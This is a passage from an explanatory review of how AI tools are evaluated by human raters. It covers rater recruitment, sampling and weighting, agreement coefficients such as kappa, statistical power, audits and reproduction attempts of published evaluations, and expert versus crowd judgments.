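# Human evaluation of AI tools: who the raters are, how far ratings are subjective, and what the studies cost

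## What it means to have people evaluate an AI tool

Human evaluation means judging an AI tool by people's opinions of it or their performance with it. In some studies, people read a chatbot's answers and score them. In others, they talk to the chatbot and then fill in a questionnaire, or they do a job with its help and researchers measure how well the job is done. Researchers and companies use human evaluation mainly where no answer key exists, as with the tact of a letter or the clarity of an explanation. Many public claims that one tool is more helpful or safer than another are based on such studies.

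In a small evaluation, a team might put the same 50 questions to two chatbots, A and B, and collect 100 answers. Three people read all the answers, without knowing which chatbot wrote which, and score each from 1 to 5. Chatbot A averages 4.1 and chatbot B 3.8, so the team reports that A is better. Each answer is an item, and each person scoring the answers is a rater (also called an "evaluator" or "annotator"). A study with N items and K ratings per item has N × K ratings in all, in this case 100 × 3 = 300.

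Those 300 ratings describe what three people thought of 100 answers. Before the team can say anything about the people who will use the chatbots, several other things have to be true:

- The 50 questions resemble the ones users ask, in subject, difficulty and wording.
- The three raters judge roughly as users would.
- A score for a finished answer tracks what users want from the tool, which may be a solved problem more than a pleasing text.
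- The raters understood the question in the same way and would give much the same scores next week.
- The gap of 0.3 is bigger than the luck of the draw in questions and raters would produce.

Another thousand answers would measure these three people's taste very precisely, but a fourth person's taste would be as uncertain as before.

### Reading, conversing and working

Rating outputs is the cheapest kind of human evaluation. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) is a typical case. For each of 30 pairs, one of three reviewers saw an instruction, a checklist and two anonymous responses, and chose between the responses. The reviewers had not written the instruction and had no use of their own for the text. Only one reviewer judged each pair, so there is no way to separate a reviewer's taste from the quality of the writing.

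In the second kind, people talk with the tool and then judge it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) tests a questionnaire on how reliable a chatbot seems. In that study, 193 adults each talked to two of five systems and filled in the form after each conversation. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues made an early case for this approach in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), arguing that someone who only reads the output afterwards can't tell whether the user enjoyed the work or felt that the result was their own. They compared four language models on five interactive tasks and found that the model that did better in non-interactive tests was not always the better one to work with.

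The third kind of evaluation measures how well people perform a task with the tool. Researchers score the result against an outside standard, regardless of what the participants thought of the experience. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had paid participants answer 396 multiple-choice exam questions with the help of one of two models from 2024. When the models worked alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8b. The gap shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Users left details out of their questions, which hurt both models, but they also caught some of the weaker model's mistakes.

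A model can do much better when tested alone than when people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models, given the full scenarios, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and a control group free to use a search engine or their own knowledge did better than that. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. The cause is less tied to one generation of models. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, a problem that a doctor rating the models' answers to the full scenarios would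 not have seen.

Cost is the main argument against running trials with real participants for every evaluation. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), a position paper in favour of testing people and AI together, still reserves these trials for systems close to release or for setting a baseline in a new field. It recommends automatic benchmarks and simulated users for earlier rounds. Rating outputs remains a fair way to find out which text readers prefer, but it is a mistake to report that preference as a finding about use.

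### Whom the raters stand for

The target population is the group about whom a study wants to draw a conclusion, usually the tool's intended users. Describing them only as "users" is too vague. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 recommendations for experiments in which some people get access to an AI tool and others don't. It recommends that researchers specify at least the population's expertise in the subject and experience with AI, and report how closely the people they recruited match the target population.

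To draw a sample properly, researchers need a sampling frame, a list that covers the population. The polling company Gallup gives the example of a list of all household addresses. In a probability sample, researchers select members from the frame at random, so that each has a known chance, above zero, of being chosen. *Nonprobability Online Survey Samples* (Cornesse and Maslovskaya, 2023) contrasts two ways of reaching students at a university. One team draws at random from a list of all student email addresses. Another advertises on the university's website and takes whoever replies. Only the first team can calculate each student's chance of being invited.

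Most evaluations of AI tools use people who are easy to recruit. A convenience sample is made up of people who were easy to reach, such as students, colleagues or volunteers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* uses the term for its own 193 participants, who were recruited through university announcements and online advertisements. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, had five raters: the author, three of the author's relatives and one other person. Larger studies often pay for participants from a panel, a pool of people who have signed up with a company to take part in paid research. Others hire crowd workers, whom an online platform pays for each small task, usually without checking their expertise.

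Recruiting raters invites selection effects, errors that arise because the people who take part differ from those who do not. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which recruited raters through the company Prolific, acknowledges that people who choose long rating tasks may not resemble a general lay audience. Selection also continues after recruitment. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes how quality checks on a rating platform can remove people with weaker English. If those people would have rated the answers differently, the checks have shifted the result.

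One remedy is a stratified sample, for which researchers recruit fixed numbers from each of several groups, such as age bands. Bean and colleagues did this to match each arm of their trial to the UK's demographics. Stratifying guarantees the mix of groups but doesn't affect who volunteers within them. Bailey and Brick (2024) make this point about commercial panels in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, where they argue that quotas for age and sex don't address whatever made people join the panel. Random selection can also produce a skewed sample, because most people now decline to answer. In one well-run American poll that Bailey and Brick cite, people with postgraduate degrees were over-represented by 12 percentage points.

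### Weighting, and its price

Analysts use post-stratification to try to correct for an unrepresentative sample after collecting the data. They sort the participants into groups, look up each group's share of the population, and weight the answers so that each group counts for that share. Suppose that 30% of a tool's users are under 35, but 80% of the participants are, because the team recruited at a university. If 90% of the younger participants and 60% of the others approve of the tool, the unweighted approval rate is 84% and the weighted rate is 69%.

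| Age group | Share of users | Share of sample | Approve | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 30% | 80% | 90% | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 |
| 35 and over | 70% | 20% | 60% | 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 |

The raw approval figure is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 84%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the population instead of the sample gives 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 69%. The 15-point difference comes from where the team recruited people.

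The correction reduces precision. Each older participant now counts for more than nine times as much as a younger one, so the result depends largely on a fifth of the sample. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish measures the loss by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. With 1,000 participants, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5² = 2,562.5, and 1,000² / 2,562.5 is about 390. The study paid for 1,000 people but has roughly the precision of a random sample of 390. The margin of error on the 69%, at the 95% confidence level, grows from about 3 points to about 4.6.

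Weighting also corrects only for measured traits. Suppose the older volunteers were unusually fond of new technology, and only 40% of all older users would approve. The true figure is then 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 55%. The weighted estimate is 14 points too high, far outside its own margin of error, and the team could not detect the error from its data. If the team had asked about attitudes to technology and known how common each attitude is among users, it could have weighted for that too. But no weighting can account for people who would never join an online panel, because they are not in the sample. Recorded traits may also be false. Bailey and Brick report a check on one panel in which more than 5% of respondents said they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

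### Scores and choices

With a rating scale, raters score one item at a time, for instance from 1 to 5. The scores show whether an answer is good or bad in absolute terms, but raters use scales differently, so one person's 3 can be another's 4. In a pairwise comparison, raters see two outputs side by side and choose the better one. This removes the effect of a rater's general severity, since a harsh rater and a lenient one can still choose the same output. However, it doesn't show whether the chosen output is good, because both could be useless.

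Some studies that ask raters to compare two outputs add answer options to recover some information about how good the outputs are, not just which is better. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, let listeners answer "both good" or "both bad". The researchers ranked the systems from thousands of these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system a strength and calculates the chance that A beats B as A's strength divided by the sum of the two. A system three times as strong as its rival should therefore win 75% of their comparisons. The researchers then refitted the model on 500 random resamples of the data to see how much the strengths varied, and ranked one system above another only if its whole confidence interval was above the other's.

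The two formats can give conflicting results. In an experiment in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, once singly and once with two responses in view. The two sets of scores ranked the responses differently in 58% of 500 comparisons. The proposed explanation, which is plausible, is that people attend to different qualities when they can see a rival response. If so, a win on a comparison site and a high average on a scale are separate findings.

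Pairwise rankings can also show false differences between systems that are nearly alike. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports a test with three models that gave random answers. Each had an accuracy of 0.5, as expected, but the pairwise method repeatedly ranked one of them higher. The comparisons were calculated from the models' numerical outputs, without human voters, so the test shows that the calculation can mislead but not how often this happens with human votes.

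### Consistency and truth

Ratings are reliable if the same raters, or others like them, would give the same ratings again. They are valid if they measure what the study claims to measure. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measures of agreement, stresses that agreement among raters is evidence only of reliability. For example, raters who all follow the same bad instruction will agree very well, but their ratings may not be valid.

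*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows that people's ratings of how useful a model is can partly reflect how it was described to them. Each of 162 people read a page that described one of six language models accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one, and then used that model for three tasks. People who had read the flattering page thought more highly of their model at the start, and the difference shrank but remained after the tasks. The quality of their work depended on the model's real capability, not on the description. The participants were paid Americans in a single session, so the effect may fade with longer use. Hiding the models' names, as the team with the two chatbots did, guards against this effect.

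### Agreement beyond chance

The usual evidence of reliability is an agreement coefficient, a measure of how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The most common is Cohen's kappa, for two raters who sort the same items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 answers "good" or "bad", each calls 90 of them good, and they agree on 90 labels. If they labeled at random in those proportions, they would both say "good" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both say "bad" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It is low because each rater labeled ten answers bad, but only five of those were the same. Had each rater called half the answers good, the same 90 agreements would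 have given a kappa of 0.80.

Kappa becomes erratic when nearly all labels are alike, a problem known as the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality, even though the scores matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, kappa was exactly zero wherever one annotator had given every item the same label. This follows from the formula because, if one rater always answers "good", observed and chance agreement both equal the other rater's share of "good" answers.

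Statisticians have proposed alternatives that estimate chance differently. One of them, Gwet's AC1, gives 0.88 for the same 100 answers that produced a kappa of 0.44. On a widely used verbal scale, 0.88 counts as "almost perfect" and 0.44 as "moderate". Which number matters depends on the purpose. A team that wants raters to find the few harmful answers among many harmless ones should worry about the 0.44, because its raters disagree on half of the answers they flag. Readers can judge this only if the study reports the raw agreement and the share of each label along with the coefficient. For other designs, Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, and Krippendorff's alpha handles missing ratings.

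### Why raters disagree

A low agreement coefficient may mean that the raters were careless. James notes that flat payment per task rewards speed, and that tight deadlines push people towards superficial judgements. But deadlines may also raise agreement if the raters all take the same shortcut.

Low agreement may also mean that the question was vague. The five raters in *The Granularity Gap* reached an average kappa of 0.58 on a yes-or-no verdict, but only 0.21 when rating the problem's seriousness from 1 to 5. They also treated refusing a request and not flattering the user as nearly the same thing, although the study was designed to distinguish them. Because the panel was small and close to the author, it is hard to say whether the instructions failed or the distinction means little to ordinary readers.

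Two attentive raters who understand the question can still disagree on whether a joke is offensive or a reply too blunt. In that case, their disagreement reflects a real difference of opinion in the population, which an average would hide, since scores of 1, 3 and 5 have the same mean as three scores of 3.

An agreement coefficient does not distinguish between careless raters, unclear instructions and real differences of opinion, so telling them apart takes more data. A careless rater who sees an item twice will often contradict the first answer, whereas someone with a settled opinion will repeat it. Clearer instructions should raise agreement if the wording caused the disagreement, but should have little effect if the raters' opinions really differ. Real differences may also follow age, culture or expertise. To check this, a study needs enough raters from each group and disaggregated ratings,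 which keep each rater's answer instead of combining them into one label per item. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* acknowledges that its check with two raters measures agreement only between that pair and does not support a broad claim about how reliably people in general would rate.

### The chance of finding a difference

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. It rises with the size of the difference and the amount of data, and falls as the ratings get noisier.

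Suppose chatbot A gives the better answer to 60% of users' questions, and the team counts the majority of its three raters as one verdict per question. With 50 questions, a standard test at the 5% level would detect A's lead only about one time in four. The team would need about 200 questions to raise the chance of detection, called power, to the usual target of 80%. Deciding how best to divide a budget between more questions and more raters takes a further calculation. Morabito and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to choose a sample of 162 participants, based on a pilot study of 18 people and a simulation that aimed at 80% power.

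A small, underpowered study that finds no difference between tools has not shown that they are equal, and one that does find a difference has probably overstated it, because with little data only a large difference reaches statistical significance. Chance can also produce a difference where none exists. Because such false positives set bad precedents in a young field, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which requires even larger samples. According to the same guidelines, testing whether a tool helps novices more than experts takes about four times as many participants as testing whether it helps at all.

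## Audits and repeats of published human evaluations

Researchers have checked published human evaluations by auditing them and by repeating them. In an audit, they read many papers and record what each one reports, such as the number of raters and where they came from. In a repeat, they run a published evaluation again with new raters and compare the results. Most of this work comes from natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text and speech, where people have judged machine translations and summaries for decades.

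### What papers disclose

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers presented at the 2019 meeting of EMNLP, a leading conference in natural language processing. In each comparison, raters had used a scale to judge a new model against the best of its rivals. In 69% of the experiments the raters judged 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. In 57%, each item received three ratings. Three was also the most common number of raters, so a typical experiment had three people judging about 100 items.

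The papers did not give the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments or the total number of raters for 28%, and for 7% Card and colleagues could not work out how many items there were. Without the number of ratings per item, a reader can't tell whether a score of 4.1 is one person's opinion or the average of ten. The papers also rarely disclosed how much their raters differed, so Card and colleagues estimated this from a few large datasets. With variation typical of those datasets, an experiment with three raters and 100 items would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 points or more on a five-point scale.

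Card and colleagues also looked for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to stay unpublished. If small studies are published only when they find large effects, they will show larger effects on average than big studies do. Small studies did show slightly larger effects, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. The audit therefore provides little evidence that researchers were hiding failures, though it is good evidence that studies were small and badly described.

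*Best Practices for the Human Evaluation of Automatically Generated Text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) had already reported similar omissions. Most of the papers it examined gave no significance test for their human ratings. Such a test estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, so a paper without one leaves open whether the winning system scored higher by chance.

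Researchers use inconsistent names for the qualities that raters judge. For *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), Howcroft, Belz and colleagues read 165 papers on text generation and found more than 200 terms for what the raters had scored. Researchers may ask raters different questions about "fluency", or ask the same question under different names, so it is risky to combine results across papers, however many raters each study used.

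Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, checked whether such criticism had changed anything. They drew up 29 recommendations for good evaluation from two decades of criticism and compared 66 recent papers with them. On average, the papers followed a recommendation 27% of the time. The researchers wrote the list themselves, and it covers automatic scoring and the choice of datasets as well as human raters, so the 27% shows how closely practice matched their ideal and isn't a failure rate for human evaluation. They attribute the shortfall to incentives, because researchers gain more from publishing a new model than from evaluating one carefully.

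In a 2015 count, about 75% of published text-generation systems were evaluated by judging the text by itself instead of measuring its effect on people doing a task. The share was later estimated at 90% or higher, based on an informal look at newer papers. If that estimate is right, few published evaluations show whether a tool helps people do a task.

Two audits were published in June 2026. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) covers how papers from 2018 to 2025 reported on their human annotators. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) covers evaluations of long texts and offers a framework for assessing how well a paper describes them. It also notes that researchers now often collect human ratings to check whether a model judge, an AI model that rates outputs, can be trusted. Poorly documented ratings can therefore do more damage than before, because every later evaluation that uses the model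 judge depends on them.

### Explanations and medicine

Explainable AI researchers develop ways to show people why a system gave a certain answer, but they seldom test with people whether the explanations make sense. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation. The team read those more closely and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included some form of human study.

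The exact figure depends on the search. A paper that tested its explanations on people but described the test in unusual words would not be among the 253. Some of the 18,254 papers were also probably never meant to help a human reader. But only very large errors would change the conclusion. If the search had missed four out of every five human studies, the true share would still be only about 3.5%.

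In medicine, researchers often test language models, but mostly on material unlike the work of a clinic. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% used data from the care of real patients, and the most common task was exam-style tests of medical knowledge. Many of these studies had an answer key and needed no raters. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare Derived from Literature Review* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed human evaluation in 142 studies and found gaps in how reliable the ratings were and how far the results would generalise. Both reviews stop in early 2024, so they describe research on models now several generations old.

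### How recent studies found their people

Audits summarize recruitment in a few numbers. The following studies from 2025 and 2026 show what recruiting raters involves in practice. They illustrate contrasting methods but do not show how common each one is.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, studied which way of laying out a model's reasoning best helps people spot mistakes. They recruited students by announcing the study in courses that the principal investigator taught at Oregon State University. Anyone over 18 who was comfortable reading English could join. Of the 64 who began, 51 finished, and the analysis includes 50. In the main text, they mention class announcements at their institution, but they disclose only in the appendix that the principal investigator taught those classes. This matters because students may guess what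 their own teacher hopes to find, or feel some pressure to take part.

The sample can represent students who take such courses at one American university, but not office workers, older people or professionals who check AI output for a living. It is also small for the questions asked. The students raised false alarms in two of 26 trials with correct answers (7.7%) when the layout was plain step-by-step, and in five of 24 (20.8%) when it split the problem into smaller questions, a gap that chance could easily produce.

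*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots that play a particular person, for use as substitutes for human participants, contradict themselves over 50 questions. To show how consistent a real person is, Kim and colleagues paid 63 people $30 each to answer the same questions about their own lives. These people did not rate the chatbots. They were recruited by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. Kim and colleagues avoided crowdsourcing platforms because they feared that workers there would paste in answers from an AI model, which would have ruined the human baseline.

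Most of the participants were in their twenties to forties, and South Koreans were over-represented. The researchers recruited in five waves and stopped once the average scores had settled. This is a reasonable way to decide when to stop recruiting from a network of acquaintances, but it can't show that people outside the network would score the same, because every wave came from the same chain of contacts. Their statistical check is even weaker, because it compares the whole group after each wave with the whole group before it. These are largely the same people, so a lack of significant differences was almost guaranteed.

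Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, recruited participants through Instagram, LinkedIn and WhatsApp, mainly among friends, classmates and their wider circles. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces with a chatbot, some of them after a warning that software would scan the text for signs of AI. Judges then saw one text by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one they thought a human had written. Visitors started 315 judging sessions and completed 76. Tabach also kept the answers from unfinished sessions, which gave 1,999 comparisons from 251 judges.

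The judges chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time, which would be very unlikely by chance if every comparison were independent. But only 12 writers received the warning and nine did not, so the 1,999 comparisons cover at most 216 different pairs of texts. If two or three of the warned writers happened to have a more natural style, the judges would have noticed it repeatedly, and the difference would have looked like an effect of the warning. The results probably apply to other judges like Tabach's acquaintances, but the sample of writers is too small to show much about writers in general.

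In *From Prompt to Product*, Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025) compared three tools that build a web application from a written description. They recruited raters through the CINT Exchange, a marketplace for survey participants, and set no eligibility criteria because they wanted a broad range of users. To remove careless raters, they set limits on time and on the number of comparisons, and began with a trial task. Raters had to find Albert Einstein on Wikipedia, and then correctly report that another page had failed to load. After these checks, 205 raters remained.

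It is unclear how many participants there were at the start, because the main text gives 282 and the appendix gives 828. Checks reduced the group to 205, which removed about a quarter of the participants by the first figure and about three-quarters by the second. The trial task alone cut the number from 404 to 205. Some of those who failed it were surely clicking at random, but others may have found the form confusing, and people who are easily confused by software are among the likely customers for a tool that promises applications without programming. The age and education figures describe everyone who volunteered the information, not just the 205 whose ratings counted, so readers can't check whether the final group was as diverse as the original one. Quome, a company in the same business, employed most of the authors and paid for the study.

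Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, came closest to a stratified sample. They hired 1,168 Americans through Prolific, selected to be representative by gender, age and ethnicity, to rate 7,266 advertisements that people had made with an AI system. Each person rated 40 advertisements, and each advertisement received at least three ratings and about six on average. The sample can represent the American public on those three traits, but people who join paid panels may be more patient with advertisements than most.

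Ju and Aral also checked the ratings against behaviour, which is rare. They ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them nearly five million times. Advertisements whose text the raters had scored one standard deviation higher had a 7% higher click-through rate, adjusted for spending. Those with better-rated images had a lower cost per click. The link is modest, but it shows that the ratings somewhat predicted how users would respond.

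A smaller or less diverse sample can sometimes be closer to the target population. *AutoReproduce* (2025) tests a system that writes code to recreate published AI experiments. Its raters were five computing and electrical engineering students, three of them at doctoral level, who spent 15 to 25 minutes on each program. Five is a very small sample, and the researchers saved time by giving the raters AI-written summaries of the original papers, so mistakes in the summaries may have affected the ratings. But the system's users are people who read research code, and a larger sample of the general public could not have judged the programs.

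### Trying to repeat the experiments

The most direct test of a human evaluation is to run it again. ReproHum, a British-funded project led by Anya Belz and Ehud Reiter, set out to organise repeats at many laboratories and learn what makes an evaluation reproducible. The project ran into trouble before any new raters started work.

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) reviewed human evaluations from the previous five years to find ones suitable for repeating. They checked whether each was practical to run again and whether enough information was public to do so. They estimate that only 5% met both conditions. With help from the original authors, the share rose to about 20%. So most of the evaluations that another team could in principle repeat required details that were missing from the paper.

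Those files were often impossible to obtain, as suggested by the title of a companion paper from the same year, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*. When the project chose experiments to repeat, only 13% of the papers had both low enough barriers and enough obtainable information. The project then found flaws in all but one of the selected experiments, serious enough to make it doubtful that a repeat would be meaningful.

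*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports flaws in every experiment selected for repetition. Some teams had made programming errors, such as loading the wrong system's outputs for the raters to judge. Others had excluded participants or answers without a rule fixed in advance, or had published numbers that did not match their own data. Readers could not have seen these flaws in the published papers. They were found only because another team asked for the materials and tried to use them.

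The organisers therefore dropped their plan to copy each experiment with its faults. They first put each experiment into a standard, corrected form and then had two laboratories run it separately. If the two new runs agree with each other but not with the original, the fault probably lies in the original or in the corrections. If the new runs disagree with each other, the method itself gives unstable results.

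Alongside ReproHum, the organisers have run a series of shared tasks, in which research groups work on a common problem and submit their results. The first two, in 2021 and 2022, were called ReproGen, and the series has been called ReproNLP since 2023. Some groups repeat an experiment from a list, while others repeat their own earlier work. The fifth round, in 2025, added ratings by language models as a sanity check on the human results.

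Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) surveyed completed repeats and found low reproducibility for both the scores and the conclusions based on them. In *How Reproducible Is Best-Worst Scaling for Human Evaluation?*, a ReproHum study, van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2023) repeated an evaluation of systems that write reports from data. The evaluation used best-worst scaling, in which a system's score is the share of times raters call its text the best minus the share of times they call it the worst. The system that came last in the original study came first in the repeat.

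In *Reproducing a Comparison of Hedged and Non-hedged NLG Texts*, Mahamood (2021) repeated his own experiment on whether readers prefer cautious wording. Although he knew exactly how the first study had worked, he could confirm its results only in part. He suggests that the results may have differed because the two studies used different types of participants. If so, both results could be correct for the kind of reader who took part.

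*Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, suggests that poor reporting may account for some of the failures, but that the quality of a text may also be inherently hard to quantify, if objective quality exists at all. Better reporting would not solve the second problem.

### How close is close enough?

Whether a repeat "worked" depends on what is compared. To measure how far scores have moved, the shared tasks use a version of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

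CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m

Here n is the number of scores for the same system (usually one from the original and one from the repeat), m is their mean, and s* is their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. A CV* of 0 means the scores are identical. With only two scores, CV* is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of their mean.

CV* is fair only if the scale starts at zero, so analysts subtract 1 from scores on a scale of 1 to 5. If chatbot A averaged 4.1 in the first study and 3.5 with new raters, the adjusted scores are 3.1 and 2.5. Their mean is 2.8, so CV* is 0.6 / 2.8, or about 21%. Without the subtraction it would be about 16%, which would make the repeat look closer to the first study than it was.

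When a study is repeated, the scores can change a lot without changing the conclusion, or change only a little and still change it. The table shows two imaginary repeats of the study about chatbots A and B, where A originally won by 4.1 to 3.8.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | CV* for A | CV* for B | Better chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 3.8 | – | – | A |
| Stricter raters | 3.5 | 3.2 | 21 | 24 | A |
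| Similar raters | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3 | 10 | B |

The stricter raters gave both chatbots much lower scores, but A still led by 0.3. The similar raters gave scores close to the originals but reversed the ranking. For someone choosing between the two chatbots, the first repeat succeeded and the second failed, although CV* alone would suggest the opposite. For someone deciding whether A is good enough to release, its fall from 4.1 to 3.5 may matter more. The shared tasks therefore also check whether repeats produce the same rankings and conclusions.

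### A standard form for reporting

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) presents a template for researchers to complete for each experiment while they still remember the details, so that other teams do not have to chase those details years later. Its five parts cover the paper and its materials, the system under test, the sample of outputs and the raters, the qualities the raters judge, and ethics. Most questions are multiple choice, so that readers can compare experiments easily. Researchers can also complete the form before they collect any data, as a public record of their plan.

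The form asks for more detail about raters than papers usually give. It asks how many there were and what a power calculation showed. It also asks whether the raters were experts, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew any of them and whether any researchers acted as raters. Other questions cover how the raters were recruited, what training they had and what else the team knows about them. *The Granularity Gap* would have had to disclose that its author was a rater and that three other raters were the author's relatives. Lim and colleagues would have had to state that some participants were the investigator's students.

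Most evidence that researchers use the form comes from the people who promote it. The ReproNLP organisers ask participating teams to complete it, which shows that it works for real experiments, and Belz and Thomson have since published a revised version. But those teams are following the rules of a shared task about reproducibility, so their use of the form is weak evidence of what other researchers do when nobody asks them to complete it. Under-reporting was one of the motives for *Illusions of the Gold Standard* in 2026, which suggests that a voluntary form has not solved the problem.

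Answering every question on the datasheet honestly does not fix a weak study design, such as one with only three raters. The datasheet also records what researchers believe they did, so it would not have caught the programming errors that Thomson, Reiter and Belz found. Other people need the rating data and the code to find such errors.

### Bad reporting and wrong results

An audit counts what papers leave out, and a badly reported study may still be right. Some of the experiments that did not state the number of ratings per item may have collected ten, and a team may have chosen its raters carefully but cut the description to fit a page limit. Good disclosure doesn't make a result correct either. Tabach describes the recruitment openly, which lets readers see how few writers the finding depends on.

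Repeats give better evidence of whether a result is true, but a failed repeat doesn't show which of the two studies went wrong. Two groups of three raters will often disagree by chance, even if both experiments are flawless. Readers' standards may also have changed between the studies. A summary that impressed people in 2019 may look clumsy to someone who has used a modern chatbot every day for years, and lower scores would then accurately reflect what readers now think.

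The experiments that teams manage to repeat are unusual in being inexpensive and well documented, or in having authors who reply to questions. Authors who keep good records may also be more careful in other ways, and if so, the many evaluations that nobody can repeat would fail more often. But expensive studies with specialist raters are also hard to repeat, and some of those may be better than average. Until more authors release their ratings and materials, researchers can't generalize the failure rate among repeats to the whole literature.

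## Experiments that give the same outputs to different kinds of raters

A change of raters is only one possible reason why a repeated evaluation gives a different result. To isolate the effect of the raters, researchers can give the same outputs to two kinds of raters, such as professional translators and crowd workers, so that the outputs can't explain any difference in scores.

Which group to believe depends on the question. Experts are better placed to judge whether an output is correct or well made, while lay people who resemble the intended users are better placed to show whether users will like it. Neither group's ratings can replace the other's. For example, a leaflet about a medicine can satisfy every pharmacist and still baffle patients.

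### Translations

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Their raters were bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) points out that Hassan's team gave no details of the workers' language expertise and no figures for agreement. A year later, some systems seemed to equal or beat human translators at WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), crowd workers made about two-thirds of the 730,000 judgments and machine translation researchers made the rest, so none came from professional translators.

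There was already reason to expect translators to be stricter. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier comparison covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little when given the chance. The suggested explanation is that people without training miss subtle differences that make one translation more suitable than another.

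*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study led by Markus Freitag, tested this on Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translation systems from the 2020 competition. Professional translators used a scheme called MQM, marking each error with its type and severity instead of giving one overall score. The crowd workers' scores ranked the systems quite differently from the professionals' scores. Many automatic measures, which compare texts without a human rater, came closer to the professionals' results than the crowd workers did.

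The rating instructions mattered as well as the raters' expertise. When professional translators used simpler rating methods, their scores also lacked the large gap between human and machine translations that appeared with MQM. The researchers chose the MQM scores as their standard of truth, so the crowd workers' poor match with them is evidence about accuracy, but much weaker evidence about which translations ordinary readers would prefer.

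### Stories

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, made a similar comparison with fiction. They used 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Raters scored the stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

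Three English teachers rated all 400 stories, first the human ones and a week later the machine ones, without knowing that a machine had written any. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, three per story, rated either human or machine stories. Karpinska and colleagues had the human stories rated on three different days, by new workers each time. In a further test, workers saw the human and machine stories for the same prompt side by side. The table shows how many points higher the human stories scored.

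| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
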